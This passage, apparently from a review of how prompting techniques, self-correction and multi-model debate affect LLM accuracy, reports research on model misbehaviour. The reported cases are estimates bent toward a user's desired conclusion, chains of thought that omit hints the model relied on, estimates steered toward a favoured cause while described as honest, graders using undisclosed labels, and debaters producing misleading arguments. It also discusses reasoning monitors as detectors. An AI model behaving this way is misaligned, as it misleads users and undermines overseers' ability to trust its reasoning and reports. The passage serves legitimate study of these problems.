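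The newest models were generally the most accurate with the neutral prompt. But when the user wanted to show that prices had not risen, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all moved their estimates strongly towards zero. When the user wanted to show a rise, the best models' estimates tended to go up. The pattern was similar when Allen and Peterson relabelled the hospitals as shops and the prices as revenue.

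The comparison between newer and older models is less certain. If a model finds no price rise with the neutral prompt, it has no reason to change its answer when the user wants to show there was none, so it will look resistant to pressure whether or not it is. One could also read "I want to show" as a request for the best case for one side, as a devil's advocate might make it. Allen and Peterson reply that a helpful model could present the case favourably without changing its estimates.

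That reply is convincing, and the result gives some support to the concern raised in the wiki. A statistical analysis is more rigorous than an ACH matrix, yet the models carried it out in ways that favoured the answer the user wanted, sometimes by choosing different methods. An ACH prompt that begins by naming a suspect might bias the ratings in a similar way.

Allen and Peterson suggest running an analysis with neutral, confirming and disconfirming prompts, and treating disagreement between the results as a warning. They did not test whether this or any other remedy makes conclusions more accurate. All 14 models in their study are older than today's leading ones. In the meantime, asking the question neutrally takes no extra effort.

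### Structure or knowledge?

The most favourable results come from instructions written for a particular kind of task. In March 2025 Anthropic reported tests of a "think" tool, which gave its Claude models a place to write down their reasoning between actions. In one test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acted as a customer service agent who had to follow an airline's rules. The tool raised the success rate from 37% to about 40% on its own, and to 57% with a prompt on how to use it. The prompt included examples of what to check before cancelling a booking, such as whether the customer had bought the ticket within the past 24 hours. On retail tasks, where the rules were simpler, the tool alone raised success from 78% to 81%. Anthropic has since recommended its models' built-in reasoning over the tool for most purposes.

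Larger tests are now available because developers have begun to package such instructions as "skills". A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with reference material or ready-made code, that a model can open when needed. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested skills on 87 tasks in fields from finance to cyber security. Most of the tasks would take a specialist at least an hour, and a program checked the results. The researchers ran each task three times with the skills and three times without them, using 18 combinations of a model and the software that runs it.

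Skills written by people with relevant expertise raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 combinations improved, by between 4 and 26 percentage points. These gains were much larger and more consistent than those from any technique in the forecasting or hypothesis experiments. The average gain on unselected tasks is probably smaller, because Li and colleagues rejected candidate tasks that showed no measurable difference between conditions.

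Skills can also lower performance, as they did on 16 of 84 tasks in an earlier version of the benchmark, according to *SoK* (2026). The largest drop was 39 points, on a task where the model already did well without the skill and the skill gave conflicting guidance. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026), performance dropped substantially when models had to choose which skills to load and when irrelevant skills were mixed in.

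To test whether models could write their own instructions, Li and colleagues had three of the 18 combinations write skills before attempting each task. These skills had the same format as the experts' but led to worse performance than using no skills.

| Model and software | Change with expert-written skills | Change with self-written skills |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | +18.2 points | −8.1 points |
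| GPT-5.5 in Codex | +19.7 points | −11.3 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | +24.8 points | −11.5 points |

This suggests that the knowledge in a skill matters more than its format. Expert skills helped most in natural science, by 29 points, and least in mathematics, by 10, and software engineering, by 12. Li and colleagues think models have already learned more about those last two fields from their training data, so outside guidance adds less.

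But the comparison isn't a clean test of structure against knowledge. The models sometimes failed to open the skills they had written, and writing them took effort away from the task. Some of the skills also contained errors stated with confidence. Self-written skills lowered success by only 1.3 points in the earlier version of the benchmark, but the figures are hard to compare because some of the tasks and skills later changed, as *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) points out. A better experiment would test a model with the expert's facts in no particular order, and separately with the expert's steps but without the facts.

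Most analytic techniques supply steps to follow but no facts. The forecasting prompt told models to start from the historical frequency of similar events but didn't provide it, so they had to remember or guess it. An ACH prompt likewise tells a model to weigh an ambassador's recall against each hypothesis, but not how often governments that recall their ambassadors go on to attack. In tests by Gema and colleagues, examples of real students largely corrected models' mistakes in predicting students' grades. An agency that has historical frequencies could put them in the prompt.

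## Do self-criticism and debate reduce a model's errors?

When a model reviews its own answer with no new information, it corrects some mistakes but also changes some right answers to wrong ones, and often ends up less accurate. Debate between copies of a model raises accuracy, but usually no more than a vote among the same number of separate answers. Criticism is more useful when something outside the model can show that an answer is wrong.

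### Three procedures

In self-correction, a program prompts the model three times. The program first gives the model the question, then instructs it to review its answer for problems, and then instructs it to answer the question again in light of the review. The program can repeat the last two steps.

In a debate, several copies of a model answer a question separately. The program then shows each copy what the others wrote and asks for a revised answer. After one or more rounds, it takes the most common answer or has another model act as judge.

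In a majority vote, which researchers often call self-consistency, a program asks the model the same question several times and takes the most common answer. The answers can differ because the program picks each token partly at random. The model produces each answer without access to the others, as when an agency averages the estimates of analysts who have not conferred.

### The arithmetic of a vote

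Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a model gives five independent answers that each have a 70% chance of being right. The majority answer is right if at least three of the five are right.

| Right answers out of five | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Five | 0.7⁵ | 16.8% |
| Four | 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 | 36.0% |
| Three | 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² | 30.9% |
| At least three | | 83.7% |

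Voting therefore raises accuracy from 70% to about 84%. With more than two possible answers, it can do even better, because the wrong votes may be split. But voting also amplifies a mistake that the model usually makes. If each answer has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority of five is right 32% of the time.

The reliability of a vote also depends on the size of the majority. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives a formula for how far to trust a vote once the votes are counted. With five independent voters who are each right 70% of the time, a unanimous vote is right 98.6% of the time, and a four-to-one vote is right 92.7% of the time. A three-to-two vote is right 70% of the time, no better than a single answer. If a program reports only the winning answer, the user can't tell which of these cases applies.

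### When answers share an error

Answers from one model are seldom independent. Suppose every copy of a model gets the same one question in five wrong, and each copy has an independent 87.5% chance of being right on the rest. Each copy is right 70% of the time overall, but a majority vote among five is right only 79% of the time. Adding more votes cannot raise that above 80%, because every copy fails on the same fifth of the questions.

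Using different models doesn't remove the limit. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on competition mathematics. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%, so no vote among them could have scored above 94.8%. Those 17 shared failures were more than twice the number predicted from how often pairs of models failed together.

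Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent votes a panel of models is worth. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The number of effective votes is

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was worth about 2.2 votes. Independent voters with the same individual accuracy would have been right about 94% of the time, but the panel managed 72.0%, and its best member 71.8%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong on 9% of the questions.

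Kohli counted an answer as right if it matched the majority of 100 people. Many of the questions were ambiguous, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings. Even so, a panel whose members all read a sentence the same way gives little more information than one model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to agree with each other when both were wrong, so using better models may not produce a better panel.

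Repeated answers from one model can overlap even more. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), Claude and Llama models voted in place of individual voters, five times per voter. Claude cast the same vote all five times for more than 99% of the voters, and using five runs instead of one did not measurably change the largest errors. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), the majority vote of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek was correct on 59.9% of trading calls, about the same as one of the models alone and below the 64.9% expected if the models voted independently.

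### When a model reviews its own answer

Early papers reported large gains from self-correction. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that some of these gains depended on an answer key. After each attempt, the program checked the answer against the key and stopped if it was right, so the model got extra tries at wrong answers but could never replace a right one. The table shows the percentage of right answers with and without the key, after up to two reviews.

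| Model and questions | First answer | After review, no answer key | After review, with answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

Replacing wrong answers with random guesses would have done nearly as well as GPT-3.5's reviews on the common sense questions, which offer five options. If the program had used the answer key to find each wrong answer and replaced it with a random untried option, up to twice, the score would have risen from 75.8% to about 88%.

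Without the answer key, the models couldn't reliably identify which of their answers were wrong. One problem asked how much Terry spends in 30 days if he eats two yogurts a day and yogurts cost $5 for four. GPT-3.5 correctly answered $75. When prompted to "find problems with your answer", it described a mistake it hadn't made and changed the answer. On the common sense questions, the wrong options often looked relevant, so the models could easily generate a reason to switch to one.

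That instruction implies that there is a problem to find, so Huang and colleagues also tested three others with more neutral wording on GPT-4 Turbo. None raised the model's score on either kind of question, and the losses ranged from 0.5 to 9.5 points.

Huang and colleagues also found that some gains attributed to self-correction came from a poor first prompt. In one task, a model had to write a text using 20 to 30 given words. Earlier researchers had reported that self-correction raised the share of words used from 44% to 67%, but their first prompt had not made clear that the text must include every word. When Huang's team added this requirement, GPT-3.5 used 82% of the words on its first attempt and only 75% after self-correction.

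### What changed by 2026

Developers can train a model to correct itself. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) rewarded a model for getting better answers on a second attempt. After training, the model's second attempts at competition mathematics were 4.4 points more accurate than its first. It fixed 14.5% of its wrong answers, up from 9.5% before training. The larger change was in the rate at which it changed right answers to wrong ones, which fell from 15.8% to 1.4%.

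For models without this particular training, the results are still mixed. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, had 29 open-weight models review their answers to questions on reading, school mathematics and cause and effect. Review lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and question set. Whether it pays depends on three numbers:

change in accuracy = (share wrong at first × share of those repaired) − (share right at first × share of those spoiled)

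Suppose a review corrects 35% of a model's wrong answers and spoils 5% of its right ones. A model that starts at 60% accuracy gains 11 points, while one that starts at 95% loses 3. The better model has more right answers to lose, and would need to spoil fewer than 2% of them to improve its accuracy.

Some of Zhang's gains were large, but they may not all reflect better reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 17% to 43% on school mathematics. Pushkin and colleagues got 67% from a Llama 3.1 model of about that size on similar problems without asking for any steps, so the first answers in Zhang's test were probably unusually poor. Some of those answers may have been cut short or written in a form the marking program couldn't read.

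*The Calibration Floor* (2026) found the same problem in two much larger models. One of them, Hy3, appeared to gain 8 points on school mathematics by reviewing its answers. But it gained nothing on the questions where the marking program could read both its first and second answers. The review had fixed the format of its answers, which a developer could do more easily with a clearer first prompt.

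Reasoning models do much of their checking before they give an answer. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) found that these models often question a step before any contradiction appears, which ordinary models rarely do. In *First Try Matters* (2025), eight reasoning models kept writing after their first candidate answer but mostly reaffirmed it. They did more of this on easy problems than on hard ones, where it might have been more useful.

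A separate review prompt may therefore neither help nor harm these models much. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), a small Qwen3 model in reasoning mode changed only 2% to 6% of its answers, and self-correction left its accuracy unchanged. Ordinary models of similar size changed 42% to 90% of their answers. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of self-correction on the leading commercial models of 2026.

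### Debate against voting

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), by Yilun Du and colleagues, presented early, promising results for debate. They had copies of ChatGPT read and revise one another's answers, and reported significant improvements on reasoning tasks. They compared debate with a vote among three answers on 100 school mathematics problems.

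But three copies that each answer once and then revise twice produce nine answers, so a fair comparison would also use nine answers for the vote. Huang and colleagues ran that comparison on the full set of 1,319 problems. A single answer was right 76.7% of the time, debate 83.0%, and a vote among nine separate answers 88.2%.

*Should we be going MAD?* (Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2023) compared several debate methods with voting and other prompting techniques, mainly using GPT-3.5. No method was best on all seven sets of questions, and debate did not reliably beat voting. Debate's results also depended heavily on settings such as the number of rounds, and the best settings for one set of questions often failed on another.

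*Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025; originally titled *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*) reports a broader test of five debate methods, using four models and nine sets of questions. No method significantly beat a single step-by-step answer in more than 20% of its 36 comparisons. Voting did better than debate in most of the cases where the researchers could use it. Deb
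ates corrected many wrong answers, but methods that changed answers more readily also made more right answers wrong.

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separated the effect of voting from that of discussion by taking a vote before the copies of a model had seen one another's answers. The table shows the average accuracy of two small models over seven sets of questions.

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
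|---|---|---|
| One answer | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Five copies, best of nine debate formats | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Five copies, vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Voting beat debate although it used fewer answers. But for Qwen, its lead came entirely from simple arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and the debate format that did best overall scored 76%. On the other six sets, both methods scored about 73%, though voting was still the better choice because it took less compute.

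Debate scored slightly higher than voting in at least one comparison. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 difficult exam questions, giving each method a similar amount of computing. A single answer scored 64.3%, voting 68.7% and debate 70.0%. A related method, mixture-of-agents, scored 71.4%. It has several copies of the model write answers, then further copies read them all and combine them. Self-correction scored below a single answer.

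Debate's lead over voting here is only about 13 questions, and the scores are the best from many settings, so some of the lead may be luck. The lead for mixture-of-agents is more convincing. A copy of the model that reads several attempts can combine good steps from different ones, while a vote can only choose an existing answer.

A later test of small models again found no advantage for debate over voting. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), debate beat a single answer by 3 to 7 points on three sets of questions, but it was no better than a vote among nine answers on two of them and worse on the third. It also used 3.4 times as many tokens, because each copy reread the others' messages every round.

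Developers seem to have adopted debate much as intelligence agencies adopted structured techniques. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026) reviewed 141 studies and found that most used a similar design, chosen by convention rather than by systematic comparison.

### Why exchanging answers adds so little

Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. They model each copy as an urn of balls, each marked with a possible answer, from which one is drawn at random. If 70% of the balls are marked with the right answer, the copy is right 70% of the time. In a debate, a ball is added to the copy's urn for every answer it receives from the others. If the other copies are also right 70% of the time, then on average 70% of the new balls are marked with the right answer, so the expected share of such balls in the urn stays at 70%.

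Within a single debate, a copy still becomes more likely to be right if the first few answers it receives happen to be right, and less likely if they are wrong. These changes cancel out over many debates. In the experiments, the copies' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the argument implies. The final vote can still be more accurate than a single answer, but the copies have influenced one another by then, so their errors are less likely to cancel out.

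The proof assumes that the other copies are, on average, as likely to be right as the copy that receives their answers, and that each copy only counts answers and doesn't judge the arguments for them. If a copy could recognise a sound argument, right answers would have more influence than wrong ones, and debate would raise accuracy. The researchers simulated an extreme case by using the answer key to stop any copy from changing a right answer. This raised Qwen's average to about 83%, well above its average with voting. Debate could therefore help a lot if models were better at telling good arguments from bad ones.

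### Assigned disagreement and models that differ

In some debate methods, one copy of the model has to disagree. Smit and colleagues tested a method in which an "angel" proposes an answer, a "devil" opposes it and a judge decides. The final answers were less accurate than the angel's first answers, partly because the devil objected even when the angel was right. When the researchers told the devil to agree 90% of the time, accuracy on a set of medical exam questions rose by about 15%, and the method went from worst to best of those tested. On arithmetic puzzles designed to have a tempting wrong answer, however, more disagreement improved accuracy. An assigned critic is useful when the first answer is probably wrong, but developers seldom know in advance whether it is.

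Instructions to disagree may also change what models write more than what they conclude. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had GPT-5.6 models and others discuss 50 opinion questions. Under friendly instructions, 71% to 96% of replies expressed strong agreement, compared with 10% to 19% under hostile ones. Yet the models ended the debate with the option they started with in more than 92% of cases. The questions had no right answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models should have changed their answers.

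In Nemeth's experiments with people, a sincere dissenter was more useful than an assigned devil's advocate. A different model that reaches another answer without being told to disagree is more like the sincere dissenter, and some evidence suggests that mixing models helps. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, teams of different models overturned 64% of wrong first-round majorities, while teams of identical copies overturned 43%.

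Zhang and colleagues also found that mixing models improved debate. With Du and colleagues' method, debates between GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B averaged 76.7% accuracy, compared with an average of 72.1% across the two single-model debates. But GPT-4o mini averaged 77.0% on the same questions by reasoning step by step on its own. Mixed debate was therefore about as accurate as the better model alone, so it is useful only if the developer doesn't know which model is better.

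The results of debate also depend on the goals the models are given. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, found that models told to win produced misleading arguments, while those told to reach consensus dropped useful objections. Models were better at finding errors when told to cooperate by giving one another truthful, informative criticism.

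### Checks from outside the model

An outside check can give a model evidence that a particular answer is wrong, which the model lacks when it reviews the answer alone. For example, a program can run code the model has written and return any error message. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) reviewed the research and concluded that self-correction works well where reliable outside feedback is available. It found no successful case on general tasks where the feedback came only from prompting a model.

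In Zhang and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o mini, the best result for debate came from AgentVerse, which solved 86% of the problems in one programming test, compared with 78% for step-by-step reasoning. Running code may explain this result, since AgentVerse's procedure for programming tasks includes it. But AgentVerse scored 59% on a second programming test, where step-by-step reasoning scored 62%, so running the code didn't guarantee an improvement.

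Other checks catch other kinds of error. A calculator can expose a wrong sum, and a search engine can find a document that contradicts a claim. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that self-criticism can't supply a fact the model didn't know. A proof checker, a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the rules, lets a model keep trying until a proof passes. A second model trained as a critic can also help, though it too may miss certain kinds of error.

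Each check covers only part of an answer. Code can pass every test and fail on an untested case, a retrieved document can be wrong, and a proof checker can verify a theorem that isn't the one the user meant.

In intelligence work, a program could check that a model's probabilities for the four Zuma tribes sum to 100%, or that a cited report contains the sentence attributed to it. But no program can look up whether a government that recalls its diplomats intends to attack. For such questions, a developer can compare separate answers from different models and ask a person to look more closely when the answers differ.

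## Does a visible procedure help readers catch errors?

Written steps help readers catch some errors, mainly contradictions and invented facts. They help much less when the writer has left something out, and long or confident reasoning can make a wrong answer more convincing.

Supporters of structured techniques often argue that even if a procedure doesn't make an analyst more accurate, it leaves an audit trail, so a colleague can find the weak step and correct it. Many researchers make the same claim for models. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) looked at 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought and estimated that almost a quarter also treated it as a way to understand how a model reaches its answers. Of 42 papers on medical AI, 16 did so.

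An audit trail works only if the written steps include whatever decided the conclusion, and if readers notice when a step is wrong or missing.

### Analysts who contradicted their own matrices

In the British trial of ACH, Dhami and colleagues found that 16 of the 25 ACH users reached conclusions that matched their own matrices, while all 16 untrained analysts whose workings allowed a comparison reached conclusions that matched those workings. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.007).

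An auditor would therefore have found workings that supported the conclusion in 16 of 25 cases in each group. Of the remaining nine in each group, the untrained analysts left no scores to check, and the ACH users left a matrix that didn't fit their conclusion. The mismatched matrix is arguably more useful to the auditor, who can at least ask about the mismatch. Heuer allowed analysts to overrule the matrix, but a reader can't tell what decided the conclusion unless they write down why they did so.

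Inconsistent scoring in the workings may also be a warning sign of error. Of the five analysts whose scoring of the clues was consistent, four named the right tribe, compared with nine of the 29 whose scoring was not. A reviewer could look for inconsistent scoring without knowing the answer, but five analysts are too few to show that this would work. The trial had no reviewers, so it can't show how many mistakes they would have found.

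### Planting a hint

A language model's written reasoning is called faithful if it is the reasoning that produced the answer. Faithful reasoning can still be wrong, and a right answer can come with bad reasoning. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) tested a model trained only on valid solutions to school maths problems. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of its correct answers came with invalid steps. Other models, trained on solutions with some of the tokens shuffled, were nearly as accurate, but none of their written solutions passed a check. Written steps can evidently help a model calculate without forming an argument a person could follow.

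Researchers can't yet trace everything that happens inside a large model, so they usually test faithfulness with hints. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If the model switches to A, the hint probably influenced it, and they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. If the hint changes 100 answers and the reasoning mentions it in 25 of them, the faithfulness rate is 25%.

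Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, before developers had released dedicated reasoning models. For example, they attributed an answer to an authority, or arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the positions of the right answers formed a pattern. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that these cues systematically changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought never mentioned them.

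*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, tested whether models disclose their use of six kinds of hint. Young reports that when the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer than reasoning that disclosed it, so readers can't take length as a sign of openness. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier cases in which a model used a hint to answer a question but wrote that it saw none.

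Young repeated the test with the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 questions. Admission rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than model size did. The rates also depend on what counts as an admission. When Young classified the same 10,276 answers in three ways, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

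Readers' ability to catch errors also depends on which text they see. Using a keyword search, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found references to the hint in 87.5% of the models' private reasoning but in only 28.6% of their visible answers. A user who reads only the answer would miss most of these references.

### Influences that nobody planted

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested models without planted hints, which critics can call artificial, by asking them 4,834 pairs of opposite questions. In one pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked separately whether the Ajay River in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina and whether the salt flat is south of the river. It answered no to the first question 198 times out of 200, reasoning correctly that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. It also wrongly answered no to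 the second question 126 times out of 200. In the example printed in the paper, the model dropped the argument about hemispheres and wrote that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents.

Each answer to a pair of questions looks reasonable alone, so a reader would need to see both to notice the problem. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the error matched a general bias towards answering yes or no. GPT-4o mini was unfaithful on 13.5% of pairs, DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning on 0.04%. The researchers acknowledge that rewording a question may change which facts a model recalls, and that this change could look like an excuse for an answer the model had already chosen.

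Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 0.04% is consistent with its poor result with planted hints, because the hint test counts only answers that a hint changed. This test counts every pair, and in the great majority of them nothing pushed the model towards a wrong answer.

Newer models often ignore planted hints, which leaves researchers with little to measure. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, instead looked for the influence of a model's own preferences. They asked models for their most accurate estimate of, for example, how many spots there are on all living giraffes. The prompt added that the user had a bet with a friend and would donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. The bias score is

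bias = 2 × (share of estimates on the good side − 0.5)

so a model that ignores the bet scores 0 and one that always favours the good cause scores 1. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 0.8, which means that 90% of their estimates landed on the good side. GPT-5.6 scored 0.16, or 58%.

In one case, an estimate below 40 million would send money to the good cause. A summary of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning shows its estimate falling from 54 million to 52.6 million, 48 million, 41 million and finally 36 million, while it repeatedly described its estimates as honest. A Qwen model given a similar bet wrote openly that it should aim for a number that favored the good cause. A reader who believed Claude's descriptions would be misled, but could notice the problem by following the estimates, which fell until they crossed the threshold and then stopped.

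Betley and colleagues warn against ranking models by these scores, because they developed most of the tests on Claude models and a low score may only mean that a model has weaker preferences. The bet is also contrived. In a more realistic test, Claude Opus 4.8 estimated the chance that the AI bubble would burst within five years. It gave a lower figure to a user who was thinking of investing in Anthropic than to one considering OpenAI.

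### What imperfect reasoning can still reveal

A common reply to these findings is that reasoning can be unfaithful and still expose a problem, and the giraffe example supports this. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint, since omitting something is different from misreporting it.

In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested how much a reader could learn from such reasoning. It gave models maths problems that were too hard for them, along with a clue to the answer. Another model, o3, then read the reasoning without seeing the clue and judged whether the first model had used one. o3 caught 99.3% of the cases in which a clue had been necessary and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the solutions that had not used one.

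Some of the clues were too complicated to decode without written working. In 21,272 runs with those clues, METR found only three in which a model might have hidden both the clue and the steps it took to decode it. This makes sense if a model uses its chain of thought as a scratchpad, because any calculation that needs the scratchpad will appear there. A short hint such as "the answer is A" needs no working, so a model can use it without mentioning it.

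Even a detector this good would raise many false alarms if misconduct were rare. Suppose models use a forbidden clue in 100 of 10,000 runs. The detector would catch 99 of them but also flag about 376 of the other 9,900, so roughly four out of five alarms would be false. A reviewer would still need to read only about 475 runs instead of 10,000.

Maths probably suits this kind of detection, because a correct answer to a very hard problem looks suspicious without proper working. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested models on matters of opinion, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The user's political leaning or other preference appeared in the user's message or in material fetched by a software tool, such as emails or browsing history. The models' answers followed the preference about half the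 time.

All 15 open-weight models were less likely to admit tailoring their answers to a preference when it came from a tool than when it came from the user. They were also less likely to admit it when they had to infer the preference than when the text stated it. Instructing the models to name the source of every relevant piece of information narrowed the gap between tool and user for seven models but widened it for four.

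Gema and colleagues then had GPT-5.6-Luna look for tailored answers. Given one tailored and one untailored answer, it would have rated the tailored one as more suspicious 71% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Seeing the reasoning as well as the answer added only one or two percentage points when the preference was in the user's message, and made no detectable difference when the preference came from a tool. An analyst who uses a model to search files should therefore not count on its reasoning to reveal that something in the files has influenced its answer.

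### Which errors people notice

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested whether readers notice flaws in a model's written reasoning. Eight hundred online workers each read a model's moral judgement about a picture and a short scenario, together with its reasoning. The researchers had checked that the original reasoning was sound, then edited some of it to remove an important step, add a contradiction or invent a detail. They asked the workers whether the reasoning contained an error and how much they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

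| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Average trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| No flaw | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Most participants caught contradictions and inventions, but fewer than two in five noticed a missing step. Some of those would have reported an error anyway, as 15.5% did when the reasoning was sound. Models given the same task also had trouble with missing steps, which were the most common flaw in the unedited reasoning of six models. Leaving a hint out of the reasoning or a hypothesis out of the ACH matrix is also an omission.

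Confident wording, such as "without doubt", cut the odds that a participant reported an error by about two-fifths compared with neutral wording, but barely changed trust. Participants who agreed with the verdict also reported fewer errors, perhaps because they checked less carefully, or perhaps because they agreed only after finding nothing wrong. The participants were online workers judging moral questions, and a trained reviewer working on factual questions might do better.

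In practice, the model reasoning that people would have to check is also much longer. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) complained that it was repetitive and badly organised, and some checked steps by searching the web or using their own knowledge. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people found summaries of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and explanations written afterwards easier to understand than the original text. But a summary can leave out what the reader needs to see. When Betley and colleagues compared summaries of Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning with the full text, the summaries made the model look more open about the bet than it was.

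### The effect of length and style

Longer explanations make people more confident in an answer, whether or not it is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people read explanations by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated the chance that the model's answer was correct. For 179 of them, the researchers varied how long the explanations were and how certain they sounded. Longer explanations raised confidence even though the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. On the multiple-choice questions it could hardly have done so, because the model chose its answer before writing the explanation.

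A model's internal probabilities give some indication of how likely its answer is to be right, but its usual explanations don't reflect them. When Steyvers and colleagues, in the same experiments, matched the wording to those probabilities so that a model with low confidence sounded unsure, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. An accurate sentence about uncertainty may therefore help readers more than additional reasoning.

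Developers often use models to grade other models' answers, and an answer's appearance affects these grades too. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists research in which model graders favoured longer answers and ignored logical errors if the final result was right. In the same research, fake references and rich formatting swayed both model graders and human judges. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites a study in which models preferred eloquent answers to more accurate ones. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that the bias towards longer answers varied between model families, so a correction that works for one company's grader may fail for another's.

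Betley and colleagues asked coding agents to grade answers that one model had written but that were labelled with the names of several models. The agents gave higher marks to answers labelled as coming from more capable models, and mostly did not disclose that they had used the labels. Telling the agents to grade fairly removed the bias in Anthropic's agent but not in OpenAI's.

A matrix or a numbered list of steps could impress a grader in the same way.

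### Reading the case for both answers

A reader who knows the model's answer may look mainly for reasons to accept it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested whether arguments for both possible answers would counter this. They gave 192 people four difficult questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question an OpenAI model from 2023, and knew that it was usually but not always right. Its initial answer was right on three of each person's four questions. Half the participants first read an argument by the model for each answer.

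People who had read both arguments moved less towards the model's answer. When that answer was wrong, they were more accurate than the other participants (p < 0.001), although the researchers had not planned this comparison. Across all questions, they were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, and the planned test showed no significant benefit. The model got only a quarter of the questions wrong, so an improvement on those alone can raise overall accuracy only a little.

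Their probability estimates were also less accurate than those of participants who had not seen the arguments. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to the model's accuracy, since people who confidently deferred to it were right three times out of four. Arguments for both sides should be more useful when the model is less reliable, or when accepting a wrong answer is much worse than doubting a right one.

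Neither group beat the model, which scored 75% on its own. In 72 conversations, a participant reached the right answer even though the model's initial answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, the participant drew out contradictions, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. Those participants succeeded by questioning the model, which readers of a finished chain of thought can't do. If the model had been consistently wrong, its replies would have helped them much less.

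In a second experiment, 106 freelancers each checked GPT-4's answers to 48 questions, spending about 20 minutes on online research for each one. Half also received a list of points to investigate, written by GPT-4 and ranked by priority. Experts judged that each list for a wrong answer had at least one point likely to lead a non-expert in the right direction. Yet people with the lists were right 73% of the time and people without them 74%, no better than if they had accepted every answer GPT-4 gave. After their research, both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones.

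## How can one tell whether a procedure works?

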